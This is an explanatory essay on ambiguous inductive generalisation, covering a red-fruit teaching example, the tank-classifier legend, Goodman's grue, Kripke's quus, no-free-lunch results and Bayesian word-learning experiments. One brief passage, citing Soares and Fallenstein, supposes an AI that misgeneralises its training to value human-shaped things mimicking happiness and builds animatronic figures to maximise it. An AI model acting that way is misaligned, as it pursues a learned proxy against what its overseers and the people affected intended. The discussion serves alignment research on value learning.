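# Ambiguous inductive generalisation: which category a set of examples teaches

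## What is ambiguous about the red-fruit examples?

Inductive generalisation is the step from a few examples to a general category. It is ambiguous when the examples fit several categories equally well. Suppose a teacher shows a learner a red strawberry, a red apple and a red cherry and says that all three belong to a category, then shows a yellow carrot and says that it does not. The category could be red fruit, fruit of any colour, or red things of any kind, because the examples fit all three. The same ambiguity can arise when a child learns a word, a scientist generalises from a handful of observations, or a computer program learns to sort photographs from ones already sorted.

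The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) put the puzzle in this form in *Identifying ambiguous inductions* and offered two answers, "red fruits" and "red objects". He left out "fruits", which fits the examples just as well.

An invented world of 100 objects makes the choices easy to count. Twenty objects are fruit, 25 are red, and 5 are both. That leaves 15 fruits of other colours, 20 red things that are not fruit, and 60 objects that are neither red nor fruit. The strawberry, the apple and the cherry are among the 5 red fruits, and the carrot is among the 60.

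The extension of a category is the set of things it includes, so the extension of "fruit" in this world is the 20 fruits. A candidate category is one that agrees with every labelled example seen so far (the machine-learning term is "consistent hypothesis"). The table gives four candidates, with the size of each extension and whether it includes each of four further objects. The last candidate includes anything that is a fruit, or red, or both. Its extension has 20 + 25 − 5 = 40 objects, because the 5 red fruits would otherwise be counted twice. Many everyday rules also join two categories with "or", such as a discount for students or pensioners.

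| Candidate category | Size | Banana | Brick | Raspberry | Spinach leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red fruit | 5 | no | no | yes | no |
| Fruit | 20 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Red object | 25 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Fruit-or-red | 40 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The carrot doesn't help the learner choose among the four categories, because it is neither red nor a fruit and all four exclude it. It does rule out some broader categories, such as "food" or "everything in the world". A raspberry wouldn't help either, because all four categories include it, and a spinach leaf would add nothing to what the learner got from the carrot.

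If the teacher says that a banana belongs, red fruit and red object are ruled out, and if the teacher says that it doesn't, fruit and fruit-or-red are ruled out. A banana is therefore a deciding case, meaning a case that the remaining candidate categories classify differently, so that its label rules out at least one of them. The brick is also a deciding case, because it belongs to red object and fruit-or-red but not to fruit or red fruit. Labels for both objects leave the learner with one category, whatever the labels are. If the banana belongs and the brick doesn't, for instance, only fruit remains. The world contains 35 deciding cases for these four candidates (the 15 fruits that aren't red and the 20 red things that aren't fruit). Even if the teacher labelled all of the other 65 objects correctly, the learner would still have four categories to choose from.

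The intended category is the one that the person giving the examples wants the learner to acquire. Inductive ambiguity occurs when two or more plausible categories fit the examples but differ on new cases. The definition specifies "plausible" because "fruit, plus one particular brick" also fits the strawberry, the apple, the cherry and the carrot, and few people would call the lesson ambiguous on that account. Yudkowsky handles this by requiring more than one simple concept that fits, "even if some of those concepts are much simpler than others".

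How many objects a learner misclassifies depends on which category it picked and which one the teacher meant. If the teacher meant fruit and the learner settled on red fruit, it will misclassify 15 of the 100 objects. If it settled on red objects, it will misclassify 35 and recognise only 5 of the 20 fruits. Both learners would classify all four of the teacher's examples correctly.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one category to another when the examples fit both. A preference for short descriptions is an inductive bias, and so is a habit of noticing colour before kind. Whether a bias is good depends on what teachers tend to mean, which a learner can't work out from the four objects on the table.

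### Vague boundaries, wrong labels and words with two meanings

Some persimmons are so close to the boundary between red and orange that nobody could confidently call them red or not red. This is vagueness, and it would remain even if the teacher and learner had agreed from the start that the category was "red things". The banana is different because the teacher knows whether it belongs to the category, and only the learner is unsure. A learner that confuses the two problems may use its questions on borderline shades.

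Mislabelled examples cause a different problem. If the teacher means fruit but mistakenly says that the carrot belongs, the intended category no longer fits the examples, and the solution is to find and correct the wrong label. In the red-fruit lesson, every label is right and the intended category fits the examples, but other categories fit them too, and rechecking the labels will not rule those out.

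In everyday use, "ambiguity" mostly concerns language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* discusses "a word or phrase enjoying multiple meanings". "Fruit" is such a word, since a tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to most cooks. If the teacher had said "fruit", the learner would have had to choose between those two senses. But the teacher names no category and only sorts objects. Words could resolve the ambiguity, since a remark like "never mind the colour" would rule out red fruit, red object and fruit-or-red at once.

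### Where the name comes from

The name is fairly recent and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI systems do what their operators want. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) considered machines that would learn from labelled examples what people value, and worried about what such examples leave out. They described ambiguities as "dimensions along which the training set gives no information", and wanted systems that could find these and ask the operators about them. The copy now in circulation, which must be a revision because it cites papers from 2015, has the problem under the heading "Ambiguity Identification", without the word "inductive".

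Yudkowsky's article followed in April 2015, with "inductive ambiguities" and "ambiguous inductions" as alternative names. Anna Salamon commented on Arbital, the website that carried the article, that she'd already had the concept "but without a name". In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed "inductive ambiguity identification" first among eight research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and credited the name to Soares and Fallenstein. They wrote that Dario Amodei and others had discussed a very similar problem that year as "robustness to distributional change", and that the underlying technical challenge was the same.

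These authors look for the ambiguity in different places. Soares and Fallenstein look for a neglected dimension. Each of the teacher's examples is either both red and a fruit or neither, so the learner can't tell which property matters. Yudkowsky looks for rival concepts. Taylor and colleagues start from the new case, the banana, and want the system to notice when the training data leave its classification "highly under-determined". In the 100-object world, the choice of approach makes little difference. Outside it, the results can differ, because examples neglect countless dimensions that nobody cares about. All four objects may have been indoors when the teacher showed them, but "indoor things" is still not a serious rival to "fruit". Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about a breeze, which matters far less to people than whether a human-shaped thing is actually human.

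### The tank classifier

AI researchers often explain the problem with a story about tanks. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) tell it roughly this way in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. In the early days of the perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, the army wanted a network that could recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. Researchers photographed a wood with and without tanks, and trained a network to separate the two sets of pictures. The network did this impressively well, even on pictures from each set that they had held back from training. To make sure, the researchers went back to the wood and took more pictures, but the network failed completely on these. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

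Tanks and sunshine go together in those pictures much as red and fruit do in the teacher's examples. "Pictures with tanks", "pictures from sunny days" and "bright pictures" are all candidate categories. A tank under cloud would be a deciding case, but the collection had none. The researchers could not detect the mistake with the pictures they kept back, because those came from the same two days as the rest. Dreyfus and Dreyfus remark that one could call this a failure to generalise, or could "equally well" say that the network had been using a different definition of the type all along. Yudkowsky adds that brightness is by far the simplest of the three concepts, so a learner that always took the simplest candidate would choose the wrong category here.

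The tank incident probably never happened. Dreyfus and Dreyfus call it a "legend" in their 1992 article and give no source. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman noticed that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story almost word for word in a 1992 book, but without the word "legend". Later writers changed the details. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) cites the 1992 article but reverses the weather, so that the tanks are under cloud. Taylor and colleagues also cite the article, but in their version the network has to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones.

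*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions from several decades, is the fullest investigation. The giveaway differs between versions and may be clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. The date ranges from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War. None of the versions leads back to a first-hand report, and those with a citation tend to lead only as far as Dreyfus.

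The closest thing to an origin for the story is a recollection by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who wrote to Yudkowsky in 2013 that it "comes from me". His email is preserved in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *machine learning and unintended consequences*. Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and suggested that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He does not mention anyone checking this. Yudkowsky's article links to the same discussion as its source, so its version of the fable is based on an objection from an audience member.

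Researchers were doing real work of this kind at the time. Kanal and Randall, both of the Philco Corporation, applied a statistical classifier to detecting "complex targets" in aerial photographs (*Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, 1964). The urban-legend essay conjectures that Fredkin had heard about their system. If so, Fredkin's suspicion was probably wrong. A 1962 report by Kanal and others describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, and Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. But the link between the talk and the paper is a guess, and a failure described in classified reports might never have become public. Kaufman first thought the story could only date from the 1980s, but withdrew that argument when a reader pointed him to the 1964 paper. His other reasons for doubt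 still seem good to me. Stories of this type flatter their audience by making experts look foolish, and nobody who worked on such a project has come forward to say what happened.

The logic of the parable doesn't depend on the tank story, and similar stories are better attested. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his laboratory that identified types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The slides for different types had been made on different days, when the bubbles in them were different sizes, and the classifier was using the bubbles to identify the bugs. This is also an anecdote, from a private conversation, but Dietterich ran the laboratory where it happened. The urban-legend essay argues that a modern image network would be unlikely to learn to rely on brightness, because engineers now routinely even out the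 brightness of training images or vary it at random.

Designers of AI systems care about this ambiguity because a system trained on examples acts on whichever category it learned. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a training set that labels happy humans as good and needlessly suffering humans as bad. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things mimicking happiness are good. An agent that learned this and looked for easy ways to produce more of what it valued might build large numbers of simple animatronic figures.

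## Can examples alone ever fix a category?

Labelling a banana and a brick was enough to decide between fruit, red object, red fruit and fruit-or-red. But several twentieth-century philosophers argued that no number of labelled examples could rule out every possible category but one, and computer scientists later reached a similar result by counting. These arguments differ a good deal in how much of a problem they pose for an actual teacher.

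### Pointing needs a prepared learner

The simplest lesson is to point at something and say its name, which philosophers call ostensive definition. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagined a teacher who points at two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". He thought this a perfectly exact definition of the number, but the learner may suppose that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. Conversely, if the teacher wants to name the group, the learner may take the name for a numeral. A learner might even take a person's name for the name of a colour or a point of the compass. Wittgenstein concluded, in section 28, that an ostensive definition "can be variously interpreted in every case".

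The teacher could say "This number is called 'two'" instead, but that helps only a learner who understands "number", and someone must have explained that word too. Wittgenstein thought teaching was still possible, because the teacher needs the extra word only if this learner, in these circumstances, would otherwise go wrong. "That is called 'sepia'" works for someone who already knows that "sepia" names a colour. "This is the king", said of a chess piece, helps someone who knows the rules but has never seen the pieces, but it won't teach a complete beginner how to use the king.

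In section 33, Wittgenstein answered the objection that the learner needs only to guess whether the teacher is pointing to the colour, the shape or the number. He asked the objector to point at a piece of paper, then at its shape, then at its colour, and to explain how he did it. People may attend to shape by tracing an outline with a finger, or to colour by hiding the outline with a hand, but no one gesture or feeling accompanies every case of meaning the shape. In section 34 he added that a learner could watch the teacher's eyes follow the edge of a circle, feel whatever the teacher feels, and still go on to use the word "circle" differently.

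Wittgenstein also considered defining "red" by pointing at something that is not red, much as the teacher in the fruit lesson does with the carrot. He compared it to explaining "modest" by pointing at an arrogant man and saying that he is not modest. He granted that this method is ambiguous but did not consider that an argument against it, because people can misunderstand any definition.

This shows that a single act of pointing can be interpreted in more than one way, but not that ten acts would fail to settle the meaning. A learner who has heard "two" said of two nuts, two shoes and two dogs will have dropped the idea that the word names a group of nuts. To prove that examples can never fix a category, one needs a rival category that fits all of them.

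### Rabbits, rabbit parts and grue emeralds

W. V. Quine described rivals of this kind in *Word and Object* (1960). In his example, a linguist is studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". The speaker assents to the word each time another rabbit appears. But the speaker may be using it for brief stages of a rabbit's life, for undetached parts of rabbits, or for the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of a rabbit and at a part of one, so more pointing will never settle what the word means.

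The linguist might point at an ear, then at a foot, and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes seems to show that the word applies to whole rabbits, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But to ask this, she had to translate the local expression for "is the same as". If that expression really means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker who is talking about parts will also answer yes. Quine thought that a translator could always accommodate the answers by changing how other expressions are translated. He inferred that there is no fact of the matter about what such words refer to. Williams (2008) calls this his "argument from below" in *Gavagai again*.

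This is a large claim about reference, but it poses little problem for a teacher, because all the translations predict that the speaker will assent to the same word in front of the same scenes. A robot that has learned to fetch undetached rabbit parts will still fetch a whole rabbit. Quine assumed that the linguist could generalise from the rabbits she had seen to the next one, since rabbits are as noticeable to her as to the speaker.

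Nelson Goodman had already attacked that step in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is *grue* if someone examines it before some future moment t, such as the start of 2040, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and, because t is still in the future, also grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are green, an emerald first dug up after t will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. An emerald doesn't have to change colour at t to stay grue, though readers often suppose it does, and Goodman complained about the misunderstanding.

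Whether grue looks artificial depends on which pair of words one starts with. Starting from green and blue, one needs a date to define grue, which seems a good reason to reject it. Goodman replied by defining a second word, *bleen*. An object is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need a date to define "green", which would apply to things that are grue if someone examines them before t and bleen otherwise.

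The trick doesn't need a date either. Suppose the teacher in the world of 100 objects has also labelled the banana as a member and the brick as a non-member, so that "fruit" is the only ordinary candidate left. Let "gruit" include every fruit the teacher has shown and every non-fruit the teacher hasn't shown. Gruit agrees with all six labels. Its 82 members are the 4 fruits from the lesson and 78 objects not yet shown, and it disagrees with "fruit" about all 94 remaining objects. If the teacher now labels a lemon as a member, this version of gruit is wrong. But the learner can redefine gruit so that the lemon counts as shown, and the new version will disagree with "fruit" about the remaining 93. The learner can keep doing this until the teacher has labelled all 100 objects and there is nothing left to predict.

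The ambiguity between red and fruit is much milder. Both are ordinary categories, and one banana is enough to separate them for good. With grue and gruit, the right example can also rule out any particular rival, but another rival of the same kind will always fit the longer list of examples.

### Plus and quus

The teacher, at least, seems to know which category is the intended one. Saul Kripke questioned even this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which presents an argument he found in Wittgenstein's later sections. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the rival to addition, a function that Kripke named "quus":

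x quus y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

The whole numbers from 0 to 56 make 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs, and plus and quus give the same result for every one. Someone asks this person for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that she has always meant quus by "+", so to be consistent with her past usage she should say 5.

The sceptic accepts the arithmetic. In Verheggen's account in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, the challenge is to justify a speaker's confidence that she used "+" in the past to mean plus. She never told herself what 68 + 57 should be. She intended to follow the same rule as before, but she had given herself, as Kripke puts it, "only a finite number of examples instantiating this function". She may answer that she learned a general procedure of counting out two heaps and then counting them together. The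 sceptic will then ask how she knows that "count" meant counting, and not some procedure that gives 5 whenever one of the heaps has 57 or more objects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* examines two direct replies. According to dispositionalism, a person means plus if she is disposed to answer with the sum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* covers critics' three main objections to this. A person's dispositions are finite, and she will die before finishing sums with enormous numbers. Some people make systematic errors, such as forgetting to carry, but are still trying to add. And a disposition is a fact about what she will answer, whereas meaning plus settles what she ought to answer. Non-reductionists reply that meaning plus is a basic fact about a person, which can't be reduced to facts of other kinds. This avoids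 the three objections, though a sceptic will think that it only names the missing fact.

Kripke thought the problem might be "the most radical and original sceptical problem that philosophy has seen to date". *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* finds that praise strange, because Kripke himself compares the argument closely with the work of Quine, Goodman and Hume. Quus is constructed in the same way as grue, but the conclusion is different. Goodman assumed that everyone knows what "green" and "grue" mean, and asked which of them the evidence entitles us to use in a prediction. Kripke's sceptic denies that any past fact about a speaker makes it true that she meant one thing and not the other. If the sceptic is right, a learner can't discover which category the teacher meant, because no past fact about the teacher settles it.

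This worry rarely matters in practice, because teachers who mean fruit agree about bananas without hesitation. But a weaker version of it is common, since a teacher who has thought only about strawberries and apples may not have decided whether olives count.

### Counting the rivals

The same difficulty has a simple form in machine learning theory. If n objects are unlabelled, there are 2 to the power n ways to label them, since each is either a member of the category or not, and all of these labellings fit the examples already given. For the banana, the brick and the raspberry, n is 3, so there are eight labellings. The last two columns of the table show the scores of two learners, one that generalised to "fruit" and one to "red object".

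| Labelling | Banana | Brick | Raspberry | "Fruit" learner: correct | "Red object" learner: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | no | no | no | 1 | 1 |

Half of the eight labellings include the brick and half exclude it. If the teacher says that the banana belongs, labellings 5 to 8 drop out, and two of the remaining four include the brick. These four also split evenly on the raspberry. The labellings always pair off because changing only the brick's label in any labelling gives another one on the list. However many objects the teacher labels, a learner that treats all the remaining labellings alike has learned nothing about the next object. In the full world, after the strawberry,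 the apple, the cherry and the carrot are labelled, 96 objects remain and the number of possible labellings is about 8 followed by 28 zeros.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). He used the term "version space" for the set of categories that a learner can consider and that fit the examples. If the learner can consider every possible category, half the version space includes any given unseen object and half excludes it, so the learner can do no better than look up the examples it has stored. Such a learner lacks an inductive bias, which Mitchell simply called "bias". He didn't mean the word as a criticism, since a learner needs some bias to generalise at all.

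David Wolpert proved the best-known general results of this sort, the no-free-lunch theorems, in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). He showed that every learning method has the same average accuracy on cases outside its training data when all possible labellings are weighted equally. In the table, for example, the "fruit" learner makes 24 predictions over the eight labellings and gets 12 right. The "red object" learner also gets 12, as would a learner that always guessed the opposite of what "fruit" implies.

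This result depends entirely on the equal weights. Weighting every labelling equally is like tossing a coin for each object to decide whether it belongs, so the examples can't teach the learner anything about other objects. Real teachers don't choose categories that way. Suppose the learner may assume that the teacher has one of the four ordinary categories in mind (labellings 1, 3, 5 and 7). The learner can then classify the raspberry with certainty, but only two of the four categories include the banana, and only two include the brick. The assumption rules out every grue-like rival but doesn't help the learner choose between red and fruit.

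### What rules out grue, and does it choose between red and fruit?

Philosophers have offered several reasons to prefer green to grue, and each is in effect a proposal for an inductive bias. Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so we should prefer "green" when the two conflict. A new scientific term can gain some entrenchment from older, related terms. This excludes grue, but it makes the right prediction depend on the history of a language. A community that had always spoken of grue would be entitled to expect blue emeralds. Entrenchment doesn't help with the fruit lesson, because people have long made predictions about both red things and fruit.

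Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, looked for the source of the preference in the learner. He connected grue with an older puzzle by Carl Hempel. A black raven tends to confirm that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", which a green leaf fits, yet people don't treat leaves as useful evidence about ravens. Quine's explanation was that ravens form a kind and non-ravens do not, and that people have an "innate flair" for telling which groupings are kinds. The carrot is like the leaf. Carrots, bricks and spinach leaves are all non-fruits, so knowing that one of them is not a fruit gives the learner very little to generalise from.

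In a passage that Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine says that the sense of similarity behind this flair is presumably a product of natural selection, in so far as it fits the regularities of nature. A follower of Goodman can object that natural selection has operated only in the past, and that before t a creature that sorted by grue would have done exactly as well as one that sorted by green. Quine's account explains why people ignore grue better than it shows that they are right to. In the same passage, Quine says that a person's system of kinds changes and "even turns multiple as one matures". Someone with several systems can sort the same bowl by colour, as red, or by botany, as fruit, and the flair for kinds does not determine which of the two a teacher is using.

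In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis located the preference for some categories over others in the world itself. He argued that a small number of properties, such as mass and charge in fundamental physics, are perfectly natural, meaning that things which share them really resemble one another. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how long a chain of definitions connects them to the perfectly natural ones, which makes green more natural than grue. Lewis used the same idea against Kripke's sceptic, arguing that adding is a more natural way to go on than quadding. Anyone who accepts that nature has this structure has an answer to grue that doesn't depend on English or evolution. The ranking is useless in practice for red and fruit, because nobody has defined either in terms of properties like mass and charge.

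In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Peter Gärdenfors treated properties as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness or size. He proposed that natural properties occupy convex regions, in which anything that lies between two members is also a member. The region for grue is not convex. Suppose someone first examines a yellowish-green stone a day before t and a greenish-blue stone three days after t. Both are grue. A stone halfway between them in hue and in time of first examination would be green and first examined a day after t, so it would not be grue.

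Requiring categories to be convex also rules out one of the four candidates in the fruit lesson. "Red" is convex, and so is "fruit" if fruits form a convex region. "Red fruit" is then convex too, because the overlap of two convex regions is always convex. "Fruit-or-red" is not, since something halfway between a yellow banana and a red brick could be only half a fruit and only half red. The three that remain include both "red" and "fruit". The test may also be too strict, because it would reject "students or pensioners", which is a sensible category for a discount. And it works only if the dimensions are already fixed. A learner whose basic dimension ran from grue to bleen would find grue convex, which is why Gärdenfors relies on the dimensions that human perception supplies.

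The AI researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a more recent version. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) conjectures that only a small summary of any physical system makes a difference to things far away from it, and that many kinds of learner, including people and AI systems, will come to use these summaries as concepts. Grue should not be one of these concepts, because the date an emerald was first seen makes no difference to how it reflects light or how hard it is. Fruit should be one, because a fruit probably contains seeds and will rot, while a learner can infer much less from an object's being red. But learners everywhere can also see that things are red. The hypothesis, if true, predicts which concepts a learner will have available, but it doesn't predict which of them a particular teacher wants to teach.

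None of these proposals settles the matter, for a general reason. Two teachers could show the same strawberry, apple, cherry and carrot with the same labels, one meaning fruit and the other meaning red things. A rule that uses only the objects, the labels and the merits of the categories must give both teachers' learners the same answer, so at least one of them will learn the wrong category. This also applies to neural networks' preference for simple features. To learn the right category from either teacher, a learner needs more information, either another example or something about the teacher.

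### Tiger, cat or animal

A version of this problem also arises in the philosophy of language, independently of grue. In the 1970s Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a causal theory of reference, in which a word like "tiger" gets its meaning when somebody applies it to a sample and intends it to cover everything of the same kind. The theory explains how people could talk about tigers for centuries without knowing any genetics. But the sample is also a member of the cat family, a mammal and an animal. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny's *Language and Reality* (1987) discusses the question of whether the speaker named it *as* a tiger or *as* an animal, under the name "qua problem", from the Latin for "as".

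All four candidates are biological kinds, so a preference for natural categories does not help the learner choose between them. Seeing more tigers does not help either, because every tiger is an animal, and "animal" would still fit after a thousand of them. To narrow the choice, the learner needs an example of something outside the category. If the teacher says that a sparrow is not a tiger, that excludes "animal", and saying the same of a lion excludes "cat". Similarly, more red fruits would not narrow the choice in the fruit lesson, since all four candidates there include every red fruit. In practice, people often settle on "tiger" without seeing the sparrow or the lion, because they tend to prefer the smaller category.

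Devitt and Sterelny answered that the person who introduces a word must have contact with a sample and also think of it under some description. A zoologist can state the description by saying "This species is called 'tiger'". The word "species" specifies which kind of category is being named, as "number" does in "This number is called 'two'", but a two-year-old who has never heard the word "species" can't use it.

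## How do people settle on one category?

People who hear several tigers called "tiger" have good reason to prefer the smaller category, tigers, to a broader one such as animals. If the teacher meant animals, the examples would probably soon include a sparrow or a zebra, and each further tiger makes the absence of other animals harder to explain. In 2001 the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths developed this intuition into a mathematical account of generalisation.

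### Why three red fruits suggest "red fruit"

The account uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Before seeing any examples, the learner gives each category a prior probability, which is how likely a teacher is to mean it. The likelihood is the probability that these particular examples would turn up if the teacher did mean that category. The learner multiplies each category's prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by their sum to get the category's updated, or "posterior", probability.

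The likelihood depends on how the examples were chosen. Under strong sampling, positive examples are drawn at random from the category. If the category has s members, each has a 1/s chance of being drawn, so the likelihood of n independent draws is (1/s)^n. When the examples fit both a small category and a large one, they are therefore more likely under the small one, and the ratio between the two likelihoods grows with each example. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call this the size principle.

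In the world of 100 objects, suppose the learner expects simple categories and gives priors of 0.45 to fruit, 0.45 to red object, 0.08 to red fruit and 0.02 to fruit-or-red. The strawberry, the apple and the cherry then have these effects:

| Candidate category | Size | Prior | After 1 example | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red fruit | 5 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Fruit | 20 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
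| Red object | 25 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Fruit-or-red | 40 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |

For the last column, red fruit gets 0.08 × (1/5)³ = 0.00064 and fruit gets 0.45 × (1/20)³ = 0.000056. Red object gets about 0.000029, and fruit-or-red gets almost nothing. The total is 0.000725, so the probability of red fruit is 0.00064 / 0.000725 = 0.88. The carrot makes no difference here because a negative example only rules out categories that include it.

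The learner can make a prediction without picking one category. It finds the probability that a banana belongs by adding the probabilities of the categories that include bananas, which are fruit and fruit-or-red. That sum is 0.47 before the lesson and 0.08 after it. The probability for a raspberry is 1 throughout.

The result is very different under weak sampling, where somebody picks objects from the 100 without regard to the category and the teacher only labels them. The chance of picking the strawberry is then 1 in 100 whichever category the teacher has in mind, so the examples don't change the probabilities of the categories. Red fruit stays at its prior of 0.08 after three red fruits, and would after five, because a run of red fruits, though surprising, is equally likely under all four categories.

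The learner can also be unsure whether the examples came from the category or from the whole world. If it gives each example an even chance of either, red fruit still rises to 0.83. Even if it gives each example only a one-in-ten chance of coming from the category, red fruit reaches 0.46 and overtakes both fruit and red object.

The priors also matter. A learner who thought that hardly anyone teaches "red fruit", and gave it a prior of 0.001, would give it a probability of only about 0.09 after three examples. The size principle alone would also favour some absurd categories. "This strawberry, this apple, this cherry and nothing else" has three members, so its likelihood is 1/27, against 1/125 for red fruit. It loses only if the learner gives it a much lower prior. Tenenbaum and Griffiths discuss a similar case with numbers. Given 60, 80, 10 and 30, people think of multiples of ten, and not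 of "multiples of ten, except 20 and 70", although the second category also fits and is smaller. The account explains how to combine such expectations with examples, but not where the expectations come from, so it doesn't answer the old question of why people disregard grue.

### One Dalmatian or three

The account makes the unusual prediction that three almost identical examples should lead people to generalise less widely than one, even though the extra two don't rule anything out. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, tested this with invented words. They asked 22 adults to help a puppet who spoke a different language pick out the objects he wanted. On some trials the adults saw one labelled photograph, such as a Dalmatian called a "fep", and on others they saw three. They then picked out the other feps from 24 photographs, which included two more Dalmatians,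 two dogs of other breeds and four other animals. The vegetable and vehicle trials used matching sets, starting from a green pepper and a yellow truck.

After one example, the adults extended the word to 76% of the objects at the middle level (such as other dogs), averaged over the three sets. After three Dalmatians, three green peppers or three yellow trucks, the figure fell to 16%. They chose the closest matches about 95% of the time in both cases, so the drop did not come from a general reluctance to select objects. When the three examples were dogs of different breeds, the middle-level figure rose to 91%. After three different kinds of animal, people extended the word to most animals.

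Xu and Tenenbaum call it a "suspicious coincidence" for three examples of "fep" to all be Dalmatians if the word means dog. Eliminating categories that don't fit isn't enough to explain why people narrow the meaning after three examples, because "dog" fits three Dalmatians as well as it fits one. A rule of always choosing the smallest category that fits can't explain it either, because people would have settled on Dalmatians after the first example. A model that counts how often a word occurs with a feature also has trouble, because all three examples are both dogs and Dalmatians, so the counts are equal.

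Children of three and four showed the same pattern with toys. In the better controlled of two experiments, Xu and Tenenbaum named a single toy three times for one group and three similar toys once each for the other, so both groups heard the new word three times. The children accepted 40% of the middle-level objects after the single toy and 6% after the three toys. They were evidently tracking how many objects had the name, not just how many times they heard it.

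To compare people with the mathematics in detail, Xu and Tenenbaum needed the sizes of categories such as "dog". Nobody can count these, so they estimated them from the adults' ratings of how similar the objects were. The model correlated with the adults' choices at 0.89, and at 0.99 once they added a preference for everyday, middle-level words like "dog" and adjusted its strength to fit the data. The added preference did not improve the fit for children, and the researchers suggest that people acquire it through experience with words. Because the researchers tuned the model to the same adult judgments they tested it on, the high correlation is weaker evidence than the fall from 76% to 16%, which doesn't depend on tuning.

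But Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected that perception caused the narrowing. People in the original experiments saw all three examples side by side, which makes small shared details easy to notice. Somebody looking at three green peppers together might spot the same dark patch near each stem and reject peppers without it. When Spencer and colleagues showed the photographs together, they found the usual narrowing, with people accepting 48% of middle-level objects after one example and 11% after three. When they showed the three photographs one at a time, for a second each, the effect reversed, and people accepted 31% after one example and 53% after three. The size principle predicts even stronger narrowing after six examples, but when the examples were shown in sequence, there was no significant difference between one and six.

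This would be a serious limit on the theory, since children outside a laboratory rarely see three Dalmatians at once. But the experiments that showed photographs in sequence had also changed the order of the trials, so that people always did the trials with several examples first. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, separated the two changes in 12 online experiments with 50 participants each. They varied the order of trials, whether the photographs appeared together or in sequence, whether the trials came in blocks, and whether the one-example and three-example trials used the same invented word.

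They reproduced both earlier results, but only the order of trials reliably predicted the size of the effect. When the single example came first, people narrowed strongly after three examples, with a difference of 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations, whether the three appeared together or one at a time. When the three examples came first, the difference was close to zero for photographs shown together and slightly reversed for photographs shown in sequence. The supplementary experiments by Spencer and colleagues, in which the three examples came first but appeared side by side, had hinted at this. The gaps there were much smaller than in their main replication, at 25% against 17% in one experiment and 16% against 11% in the other. Spencer and colleagues had taken these results as a sign that the order made no difference.

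Lewis and Frank attribute the order effect to what people treat as the evidence. Someone who has just seen three Dalmatians may treat the next one as a fourth example and generalise narrowly from it. This is a good explanation of why the single example lost its usual effect, but it doesn't explain why using a different word for the single Dalmatian made no difference. People should take a new word as a sign that a new lesson has begun. Lewis and Frank suggest that people paid little attention to the words, which they were not tested on. They also offer a reason for the slight reversal with sequential photographs, but call it "highly speculative".

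On the main point, Lewis and Frank have the better case, because their experiments were larger and varied the two factors separately. Trial order also can't explain the result with children, because each child saw either one example on every trial or three on every trial. There is still some evidence against the Bayesian model. It predicts that children who know more about the categories should narrow more after several similar examples, but two experiments with preschoolers found that these children generalised more broadly.

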